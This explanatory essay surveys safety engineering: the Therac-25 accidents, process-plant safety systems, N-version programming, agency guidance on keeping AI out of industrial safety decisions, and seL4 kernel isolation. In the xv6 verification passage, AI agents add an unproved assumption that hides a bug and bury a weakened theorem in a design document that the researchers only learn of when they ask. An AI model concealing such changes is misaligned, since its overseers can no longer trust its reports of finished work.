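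AECL did more direct harm with another figure, which it gave to hospitals after the Hamilton accident. It suspected that one of the turntable's switches had failed briefly, but it could not reproduce the failure and told the FDA that it could not be certain of the cause. It nevertheless redesigned the switch arrangement to tolerate one wrong signal, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

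*Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, suggests that AECL may have multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and it covers only the causes included in the analysis. Suppose that switch failures caused an overdose once in 100,000 treatments and software errors once in 10,000. Making the switch failures 100,000 times rarer would reduce the total from 11 to about 10 overdoses per 100,000 treatments, or by about 9%.

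The staff at Yakima believed the claim. When a patient developed striped burns in December 1985, they looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the marks. Their physicist later wrote that, after such an improvement, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL told them in February 1986 that no malfunction could have caused the injury, and the first Tyler accident happened less than a month later.

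*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) extends this criticism to calculated probabilities in general. In 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading accident reports, Leveson always found an earlier risk assessment that had been used to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Leveson also argues that anyone who knows enough about a particular software flaw to estimate its probability knows enough to fix it. As an alternative, Leveson points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarine that was in the programme.

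Accident reports can show that a low calculated risk is poor protection against a cause the analysts overlooked, but not how often such calculations mislead, because the reports leave out systems that were assessed and had no accident. Leveson and Turner agreed with AECL's later analysts that a fault tree can be useful for showing which single failures and combinations of failures lead to harm, even where its numbers mean little.

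### Stopping the beam after one pulse

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, and AECL spent more than a year revising its plan to fix the machine. The early versions relied largely on software changes, though the first included a new hardware circuit to shut off the beam. After the second Yakima accident, an FDA director wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine, and the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable.

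The final plan of July 1987 had two main hardware protections. The turntable interlock would keep the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. A potentiometer, which measures rotation electrically, would show operators the turntable's position independently of the three switches. Another interlock would ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays.

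The second protection was a single-pulse shutdown. An accelerator delivers its beam in short pulses, and the old software had shut off the high voltage only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit compared the ion chambers' signal with a fixed threshold and prevented further pulses as soon as one pulse exceeded that threshold. It worked independently of the software, so it would stop the beam whether the excess came from a typing error, an overflowing counter or a fault nobody had found.

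The two protections cover different failures. At Tyler, the turntable was in the position the corrected prescription required, so a check on its position alone would probably not have detected a problem. At Yakima in 1987, the turntable was wrongly in the field-light position, which had no ion chamber to send the circuit a signal. Some users wanted a fixed chamber that would stay in the beam regardless of the turntable's position, and the hospitals at Yakima and Halifax chose to have one.

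Others had asked for an independent check on the turntable much earlier. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer for this in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock that November. The Vancouver clinic had fitted its own interlock to check the current from the electron gun, the source of the beam, but AECL called the interlock redundant.

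Hardware still needed careful review. The FDA found that AECL's description of the turntable circuit had confused high and low signals. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous software functions. The consultant found no faulty paths through the code for scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex for him or her to be confident that it was reliable. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks for both functions. This was a sensible use of the inspection because it made the machine depend less on software whose reliability was in doubt. Researchers later used formal analysis to study which parts of another radiotherapy machine had to work.

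### Wrong requirements and independent limits

Leveson holds that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements: the program meets its specification, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. Leveson and Turner had already called the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. On this view, checking that software meets its specification does little for safety, and engineers should put more effort into working out what the specification should include. Leveson bases the claim on long experience rather than a count of accidents.

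A defender of interlocks can reply that an independent limit helps whether the programmer misread the specification or the specification didn't account for operators correcting their typing. The single-pulse circuit stops an excessive pulse in both cases. Its requirement is also much simpler than the treatment software's, so engineers have a better chance of getting it right.

Interlocks can guard against software errors, but someone has to foresee a danger before they can build an interlock against it. Therac-25 users complained of design problems that caused doses 10 to 30% too low. A circuit that only blocks high pulses cannot correct an underdose, which may leave a tumour alive. Preventing underdoses still requires correct treatment software and a correct specification. Leveson wants protection against software errors in both the software and the system around it.

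### A broken diode in Białystok

Hardware interlocks can fail too. One failed on 27 February 2001 at the Białystok Oncology Centre in Poland, overexposing five patients to radiation. The centre was treating them with a Neptun 10P, a Polish version of the French accelerator type from which AECL and CGR had developed the Therac-6. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts and published their findings in *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004).

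The machine monitored the beam with two ion chambers and ran a start-up test to check that the monitoring worked. If the test failed, a signal passed through a diode to an interlock that kept the beam off. At some point the diode had broken, which blocked the signal. The broken diode therefore had the same effect as a successful test, and the console showed a green light. In a railway track circuit, by contrast, a broken wire makes the signal show stop.

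A power cut that morning interrupted a treatment. At about the same time, a fuse failed in the power supply that both ion chambers shared. This common-cause failure made both chambers give the same false low reading, so the machine's control circuit increased the current to the filament that supplies the electrons. A separate limit on this current could have reduced the harm, but it was set too high. According to the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, staff had raised it because of the low reading.

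The console showed about 100 units a minute instead of the usual 300. A physicist lengthened the backup timer from 1.3 to 1.5 minutes so the treatment could finish. After patients reported itching and burning, the physicists measured a dose rate 37 times normal for that type of beam. Bone samples from three of the patients later indicated that they had received about 60 to 80 grays instead of the prescribed 2 to 2.5. All five patients needed surgery.

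The manufacturer said that the machine could not produce such a high dose rate. IAEA experts reproduced the two faults and measured more than 100 grays a minute at the highest current setting. An earlier inspection had also tested the faults separately and found that the machine would not start with the fuse removed and the diode intact, so a working interlock would have prevented the accident.

Both faults had to be present at once, but this was more likely than it sounds because the first could go unnoticed until the second occurred. Suppose a diode breaks once in 20 years on average. If engineers test the interlock once a year, a break goes unnoticed for about six months, and the interlock is out of action 2.5% of the time. If the machine tests it before every treatment, at intervals of 15 minutes, the interlock is out of action less than one millionth of the time. International standards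 issued after the Neptun was designed require such a test before or between treatments, and the test must cover both the monitor and the path to the interlock.

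## Separate safety systems in process plants, from the 1990s

The circuit added to the Therac-25 to stop the beam after one bad pulse did not rely on the treatment software. Refineries and chemical plants apply the same separation to an entire site. One control system runs the process, and a second system with its own instruments shuts it down if the first loses control. Since the late 1990s, international standards have set out how engineers should design the second system and how reliable it must be.

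### Two sets of instruments on one vessel

Suppose gas flows into a reactor vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the desired value and adjusts a valve to correct any difference. Engineers call this the basic process control system. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps letting gas in, and the vessel may burst.

A safety instrumented system protects against this. Its own sensor sends readings to its own controller, called a logic solver. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the logic solver closes a separate inlet valve, which puts the vessel in a safe state.

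If the control and safety systems shared a sensor, one stuck sensor could both cause the dangerous pressure and prevent the shutdown. IEC (2003), guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives a shared valve as an example of the same problem. Separation also lets staff change the control system, which they do often, without reassessing the safety system each time. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), advice from an industry group called the 61508 Association, adds that separation makes the safety system easier to secure against attackers and reduces the analysis needed to show that it works. Shrinking the trusted base also reduces the analysis needed.

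The control system still affects how often accidents happen, because every time it loses control, the safety system has to act. The IEC warns that uncontrolled changes to the control system can mean the safety system has to act more often.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 ask for

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. Both concern functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs.

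Engineers first estimate how often each dangerous event would happen without the safety system, then decide how often they can tolerate it. Suppose control failures would overpressure the vessel once in 10 years, and the company tolerates this once in 20,000 years. The safety system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of failure on demand of 0.0005. The standards group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels.

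| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The vessel needs level 3. The level applies to the complete safety function, so the sensor, logic solver and valve must meet it together. Engineers must then specify what the system measures, the value at which it acts, what it does, how fast it does it and how often staff will test it. The standards also cover maintenance, later changes and any bypass that staff need for testing while the plant runs.

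IEC also limits the reliability a company may claim. A company cannot claim that a control system has less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the system meets the safety standard. It also cannot claim that a single safety function fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, whatever failure rate it calculates, because design errors and common causes of failure limit real performance. These limits partly answer the objections to calculated probabilities that followed the Therac-25 accidents.

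In Britain, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assess major-hazard sites against IEC 61511 or an equivalent standard. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, a site's safety report must show a direct link between each safety system and the hazard it protects against.

### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A shutdown valve that sticks open, like the broken diode in Białystok, can go unnoticed until someone tests it or it has to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

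Suppose a channel, meaning one complete chain of sensor, logic solver and valve, has one such failure per million hours on average. This rate, λ, is about one failure in 114 years. Staff test the channel once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours, and they repair any fault they find. At a time t after a test, the chance that the channel has already failed is about λt. This chance grows steadily from zero to λT, so its average over the year is

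λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

The channel would miss about one demand in 230. It reaches level 2, but the vessel needs level 3.

The company can add a second channel that can also shut the inlet on its own. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is

(λT)²/3 ≈ 0.000026.

This is slightly more than 0.0044 squared, because both channels are most likely to be in a failed state late in the year, shortly before the test. In theory, the pair reaches level 4 and fails on about one demand in 39,000.

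### One shared cause

The channels may not fail independently. The same sludge can block both sensors, and the same technician can set both to the wrong limit. A common way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of all failures disables both channels at once. With β = 5%, the average becomes

(0.95 × λT)²/3 + 0.05 × λT/2 ≈ 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024.

This is more than nine times the figure for independent channels, and the shared causes account for about 90% of it. The pair drops from level 4 to level 3 but still meets the vessel's target. At 0.00024 failures per demand and one demand every 10 years, an overpressure would occur about once in 41,000 years.

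The calculation also shows that money is better spent on reducing common-cause failures than on adding a third channel. A third channel that could shut the inlet on its own would only reduce the figure to about 0.00022, if the shared causes disabled it too. Reducing the common-cause fraction from 5% to 2% would reduce the figure to about 0.00011. Engineers can lower this fraction by using different types of sensor, mounting them apart, or having different people maintain them. IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) gives example methods for dealing with both hardware failure probabilities and common causes, but the fraction for a particular plant remains an estimate.

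IEC applies the same reasoning to complete systems. Two copies of a system that fails on one demand in 3,300 would together fail more often than the one in 10 million that multiplication gives, because they share a technology, a specification and often the same maintenance staff. IEC suggests backing the first system with a simple relay circuit that fails on one demand in 130. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one in 430,000, and the real rate will be somewhat higher. Each system must also be able to prevent the accident by itself. A level sensor is a poor backup for a pressure sensor if the vessel could exceed its pressure limit before the level sensor shows a high level.

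### Two-out-of-three voting

When either of two channels can shut down the plant, a fault in one can cause a spurious trip. This interrupts production, and operators may need the safety system during the restart. Many plants therefore use three channels and shut down when any two signal for it, so a single faulty channel cannot stop the plant or prevent a shutdown.

The table uses the same failure rate and yearly test as before. It also assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in 10 years, and that staff repair the channel within a day.

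| Arrangement | Missed demands, independent failures | Missed demands, 5% common-cause | Spurious trips, independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | About once in 6,000 years |

With independent failures, two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many demands as a pair, because any of three pairs of channels can fail. When the calculation includes shared causes, the difference is small, and voting avoids nearly all the spurious trips. If shared causes made 5% of false signals appear in all three channels at once, the plant would shut down needlessly about once in 200 years instead of once in 6,000.

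### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of a program share every error in it, so running three copies gives no protection against a software fault. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is meant to address this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and then voting on the programs' outputs. Calculations of its benefit assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

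Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

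Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. At these rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. The researchers found 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

One shared fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. This made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231. About half of the faults found in the experiment involved two or more programs.

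Writing the programs independently therefore did not make their failures independent, at least for this task. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the shared faults.

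Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, though their experiment does not show that a second version is useless. They suggested postponing the use of such systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available.

Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026), large language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are experimenting with them again. But these versions are not necessarily independent, because programs written by one model could easily contain the same mistakes, as the students' programs did.

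### A complex channel and a simple one

Programs fail together partly because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two channels fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on each hard demand, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates. To calculate the true figure, engineers need to know how often demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other, and they rarely do.

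Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this problem for one type of design, which has two channels that can each put the plant in a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, but channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail to meet the critical requirement.

The argument goes as follows:

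1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. A system failure therefore requires both that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A fails.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, hard and easy alike. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

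probability of system failure on demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

Here p_A is the chance that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the chance that B is imperfect, not B's failure rate.

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and one discovery can change the estimates of both. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the hazard, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a problem common to both channels, and assume that such a problem always makes the system fail. The bound becomes approximately

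C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the result is 0.00002. If engineers improved both channels until P_A and P_B were 0.0001, the product would shrink to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 0.00001. As with the two pressure channels, the shared causes set the limit. Guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends claiming no less than 0.00001 for common-cause faults.

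The formula applies only if the two channels share almost no equipment, C covers every remaining reason to link the estimates, and B is simple enough to justify a claim of perfection. If engineers find a single fault in B during final testing or analysis, the claim fails and they must replace the whole channel. A mathematical proof that B meets its specification supports the claim but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. The formula leaves out hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

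P_B is the weakest part of the method. Random testing can support an estimate of about 0.0001 for P_A, but P_B is an expert's degree of belief, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing it. They deliberately chose a cautious value, 0.01, for their example.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. This second system adds its own risk of spurious trips, which Littlewood and Rushby include in a fuller calculation.

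They also describe an aircraft incident in which one design mistake disabled both the fuel transfer and an independent alarm. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated healthier. That computer could not send data, so its commands never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Both failures happened because the designers had judged the health of the computers wrongly.

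### A missing padlock at Buncefield

Reliability calculations assume that the safeguard is switched on. Leaving a channel disabled for one week a year adds about 0.019 (7/365) to its probability of failure on demand, more than four times the 0.0044 from hidden hardware failures.

*Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major-hazard sites, describes how both protections against overfilling a tank were out of action on the same night at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Tank 912 was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. A single gauge showed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms at increasing heights, so the alarms were not independent layers of protection. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and none of the alarms could sound.

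Above them was an independent switch that should have closed the incoming valves and sounded its own alarm. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the company that installed and maintained the switch. That company's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After routine tests, which were meant to reveal hidden failures, the lever stayed in a position that disabled the switch or could drop into it.

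Petrol began to overflow by 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 6 a.m., probably ignited by a spark as the firewater pump started. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not log every failure, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was unreliable. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

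An alarm for a gauge reading that stays constant while fuel flows in might have caught the problem. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system included such an alarm. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the depot's system already had one, but staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912.

The COMAH Competent Authority also found that the depot had used each protection as an excuse for neglecting the other. It relied more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable, and more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable. Managers never examined the two together. A calculation based only on hardware failure rates does not include this kind of dependence. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

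### Safety controllers within reach of a network

Older safety systems often had no data connection to the control system. The 61508 Association describes how this separation has weakened in stages. Some plants added a simple data link between the two systems. Others put both on one network, and sometimes let engineers program both from the same workstation. A few run control and safety functions in the same logic solver. Sharing reduces the equipment needed and gives operators a fuller picture of the plant, but the association warns that the risk of cyberattack increases with each step.

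In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the plant's networks to the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and loaded their own code from there. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

The controllers used three processors with two-out-of-three voting, which gives no protection against someone who can change the program on all three. Some controllers detected a fault during the attackers' interference and shut down the process. Nobody was hurt, and the unexplained shutdown led to the malware's discovery.

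The plant's safety system was not properly isolated, because less protected computers could reach the safety workstation over the network and the key did not block the last step, loading a new program. Operators may need to see the state of the safety system, but a link that only carries data out would let them do so without letting anyone send a new program in. Turning the key back after each authorised change would have physically blocked new programs, and no software could have overridden it.

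### Guidance on AI in industrial control

Companies are now connecting AI systems to the same plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

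The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. They expect language models to be used mainly on business networks, with data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models can run closer to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of wear.

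Voluntary guidance from CISA and other agencies recommends that a plant push data out to an AI system, ideally over a one-way connection, and give it no permanent access to the control network, so that the system doesn't become a way into the plant. This kind of isolation was missing in the Triton attack. The agencies also want companies to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If an AI system performs below set limits, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control, and staff should have a plan for bypassing or replacing the system.

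A person who approves an AI system's recommendations becomes part of the trusted base, possibly a weak part. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and that relying on AI can erode the skills they need to run the plant without it. The Buncefield supervisors had come to rely on their alarms in much the same way.

A separate safety system limits the harm from an AI system's mistakes. Suppose an AI system adjusts the pressure in the reactor vessel, and its mistakes double the rate of demands on the safety system to one every 5 years. With the two-channel safety system and 5% common-cause failures, an overpressure would then happen about once in 21,000 years, still just within the company's target. This holds only if the AI system cannot affect the safety channels. If it could also change the pressure at which they act, a single error could both raise the pressure and prevent the shutdown.

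## Isolating components inside an operating system, from 2006

A refinery can install a second set of instruments, but a pacemaker or a small drone usually runs its critical and ordinary software on one computer. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Gernot Heiser's microkerneldude blog, uses the pacemaker as an example. Early models needed at most a few hundred lines of code to read a sensor and drive an electrode. Doctors now adjust the device by radio, and its communication software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Heiser assumes that an attacker will take over that software, which leaves only the operating system to protect the few hundred lines that keep the patient alive.

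### One fault in two operating systems

A processor has a privileged mode and a user mode. Software in privileged mode can control every device and change the page tables, which list the memory that each program may read or write. Software in user mode can do neither, and the processor checks each of its memory accesses against the page tables. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in privileged mode.

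Linux and other mainstream systems put most of their functions in one large kernel, including drivers, the programs that operate devices such as network cards. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that such systems have tens of millions of lines of code. With 1 to 3 bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of bugs. A microkernel contains only the functions that need privileged mode. Drivers, the file system and the network software run as separate processes in user mode, each with its own memory.

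Suppose a network driver miscalculates an address and tries to write a packet over memory that belongs to the file system.

| Stage | Single-block kernel | Microkernel |
|---|---|---|
| The driver writes to the wrong address | The processor allows it, because the driver shares the kernel's memory | The processor refuses, because the driver's page table does not include the address |
| Just afterwards | Nobody notices, and the file system holds damaged data | The microkernel stops the driver and reports the error |
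| Later | The file system saves the damage to disk, or the whole computer crashes | Another process starts a fresh copy of the driver |
| What the user may lose | Files and all running programs | The network connection for a moment |

The separated processes cooperate by sending each other messages through the microkernel, which checks that the sender is allowed to contact the receiver. A faulty driver can still send wrong data to a process it is allowed to contact, so the receiver has to check the data it gets.

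### Fault injection in MINIX 3

Tanenbaum, Herder and Bos, computer scientists in Amsterdam, argued for this design in their 2006 article *Can We Make Operating Systems Reliable and Secure?* Their system, MINIX 3, had a kernel of about 4,000 lines. Drivers had to go through the kernel to operate a device, and the kernel checked each request against a list of what that driver was allowed to use. A process called the reincarnation server started the drivers, checked on them regularly, and replaced any that crashed or stopped responding.

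Herder and colleagues tested MINIX 3 by altering the machine code of running drivers to imitate common programming errors. In an experiment published in 2007, they injected 12,500 faults into a network driver, one at a time, which caused 347 detectable failures. The driver detected an inconsistency and shut itself down in 226 cases, the processor caught an illegal operation in 109, and the driver stopped responding in 12. MINIX 3 recovered from all 347 failures. In tests on real hardware, however, a few recoveries failed because the faulty driver had left the network card in a state that only a low-level reset could clear.

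In a larger series of tests in 2009, the researchers put 3.4 million faults into four network drivers. None crashed the operating system. The computer hung once, apparently because of faulty hardware. They had used earlier rounds of testing to find and close gaps in the isolation, so this result applies to the improved design.

These experiments are good evidence that isolation contains accidental driver faults. They are weaker evidence about attackers, who can choose which faults to cause. Testing network drivers also favoured recovery, because network software resends lost packets and users barely notice a restart. If a printer driver crashes halfway down a page, the replacement driver cannot determine which lines have already been printed.

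### Permissions as capabilities

Most operating systems allow or refuse a request based on who makes it. This can go wrong when one program acts for another. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a case in which a compiler had permission to update a billing file. A user asked the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler was entitled to write there, and the output replaced the billing records. Security engineers call a program in the compiler's position a confused deputy.

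A capability avoids the problem by combining the name of an object with permission to use it. In such a system, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on.

seL4, a microkernel whose first proof dates from 2009, uses capabilities for individual pieces of memory and individual communication channels. A process can derive a new capability from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer, and give it to another process. It can also revoke the capability later. A designer might give a pacemaker's radio software one capability for the radio and one for a channel to the control loop, and none for the control loop's memory. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies the same arrangement to AI agents and their tools.

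seL4 also uses capabilities to prevent one process from exhausting the memory that others need. At start-up, the kernel hands all free memory to an initial process, which divides it among the others. Any process that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new channel, has to supply the memory for it from its own share.

A process can also do harm by using too much processor time. In the early separation kernel at Malvern, one component could stop all the others this way. A version of seL4 for systems with mixed levels of criticality limits each task's processor time. A network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the time for other work whatever the driver does. In March 2026, Heiser expected the proof for this version in 2027.

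### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. At the same error rate as larger systems, it would still have between 10 and 36 bugs, and any of them could defeat the isolation. Heiser notes that attackers have found critical weaknesses in several commercial microkernels. But the small size makes a full proof feasible. The effort grows with roughly the square of the length of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

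Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs. If B(X) is the set of all the ways X can behave, the chain establishes that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

The right-hand step, called functional correctness, means that the C code never does anything the specification does not permit, which rules out crashes and memory errors inside the kernel. The left-hand step means that nobody has to trust the compiler, a program of hundreds of thousands of lines. Together, the two steps let engineers reason about the specification alone, because a rule that holds for everything the specification permits also holds for the machine code.

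A specification can itself be wrong, so the team also proved that the specification enforces access control. According to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), the security proofs show that an application cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), learn information without authorisation (confidentiality), or interfere with another application's access to resources (availability). The confidentiality proof shows that seL4 can serve as a separation kernel of the kind Rushby proposed in 1981.

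Much of the benefit came before the proofs were complete. Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues report in *Kernel Development for High Assurance* that, at an early stage, the work had already led to 109 changes in the specification and 37 in a prototype. One error was in a function that moved a capability from one place to another. It took the same arguments as the function for copying a capability, but some cases that were harmless when copying would have violated security when moving.

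### What a proof costs

Estimates of the original effort differ mainly in what they include. Heiser gives 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, excluding tools that other projects could reuse. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22, and other accounts give 25 to 30. Heiser considers the cost no higher than that of conventional high-assurance development, but says only a widely reusable component can justify it.

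AI has since reduced the human work considerably. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the complete kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. If both researchers worked on it every day, it took about 0.03 person-days per line, one sixteenth of Kleppmann's figure for seL4.

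The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of human effort. After a change to the kernel, the agents typically needed only about 35 minutes to repair the proof.

The two proofs do not cover the same things. The xv6 proof includes several processor cores running at once, the boot code, and devices that write to memory. seL4's confidentiality proof shows that one process cannot read another's secrets, but the xv6 proof does not. The xv6 proof also does not show that the system will ever produce an answer.

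Verification uncovered ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one of which undermined isolation between programs. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a fast local store called a cache. When xv6 reused memory for a new program, the cache could still contain the old program's instructions, and the processor might run those instead. The researchers also found an error in the official processor model that their proof relied on.

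A proof checker rejects false proofs but accepts true theorems that are useless. At one point the theorem about surviving a power failure assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk, so it did not cover data that a crash might damage. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. Another agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug that the agent had not noticed.

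People therefore have to read the final theorem, even if they never read the proof. For xv6, the definitions behind the theorem take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to design most of the intermediate concepts themselves, because the agents were poor at it. Their result shows that two experts can now verify a small kernel with little effort, but newcomers might need much longer.

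### A red team inside a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of isolation on real vehicles between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. Engineers moved the computer's software onto seL4 and put the camera software, with its own copy of Linux, in a separate partition. The partition had no capabilities for the components that handled flight commands.

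In a 2015 trial, the organisers let a red team, hired to act as attackers, start inside the camera partition. In six weeks, the team could not break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017, attack software ran on board during a flight, some of it in the camera system and some from an infected USB stick. It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

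Starting the team inside the aircraft made the test more demanding because it assumed the outer defences had already failed. Anderson's 1972 objection to judging security by break-in attempts still applies, but the trial added to the proof by testing a real configuration on real hardware. The result holds only for attacks from the camera partition. A team that started inside the component that relays flight commands would have had legitimate authority to send those commands, and the kernel would have delivered them.

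DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to "steal this drone". According to Heiser, nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

### What stays in the trusted base

Because of the seL4 proofs, people no longer have to take the kernel's C code on trust, but they still have to trust the following items.

| Item | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory chips | The proof assumes that they follow their specification |
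| Devices that write to memory directly | Page tables do not restrict them |
| Timing | The processor's specification does not state how long instructions take |
| Boot code and hand-written assembly code | The proof assumes that they are correct |
| Configuration | The kernel enforces whatever permissions the designer hands out, including mistaken ones |
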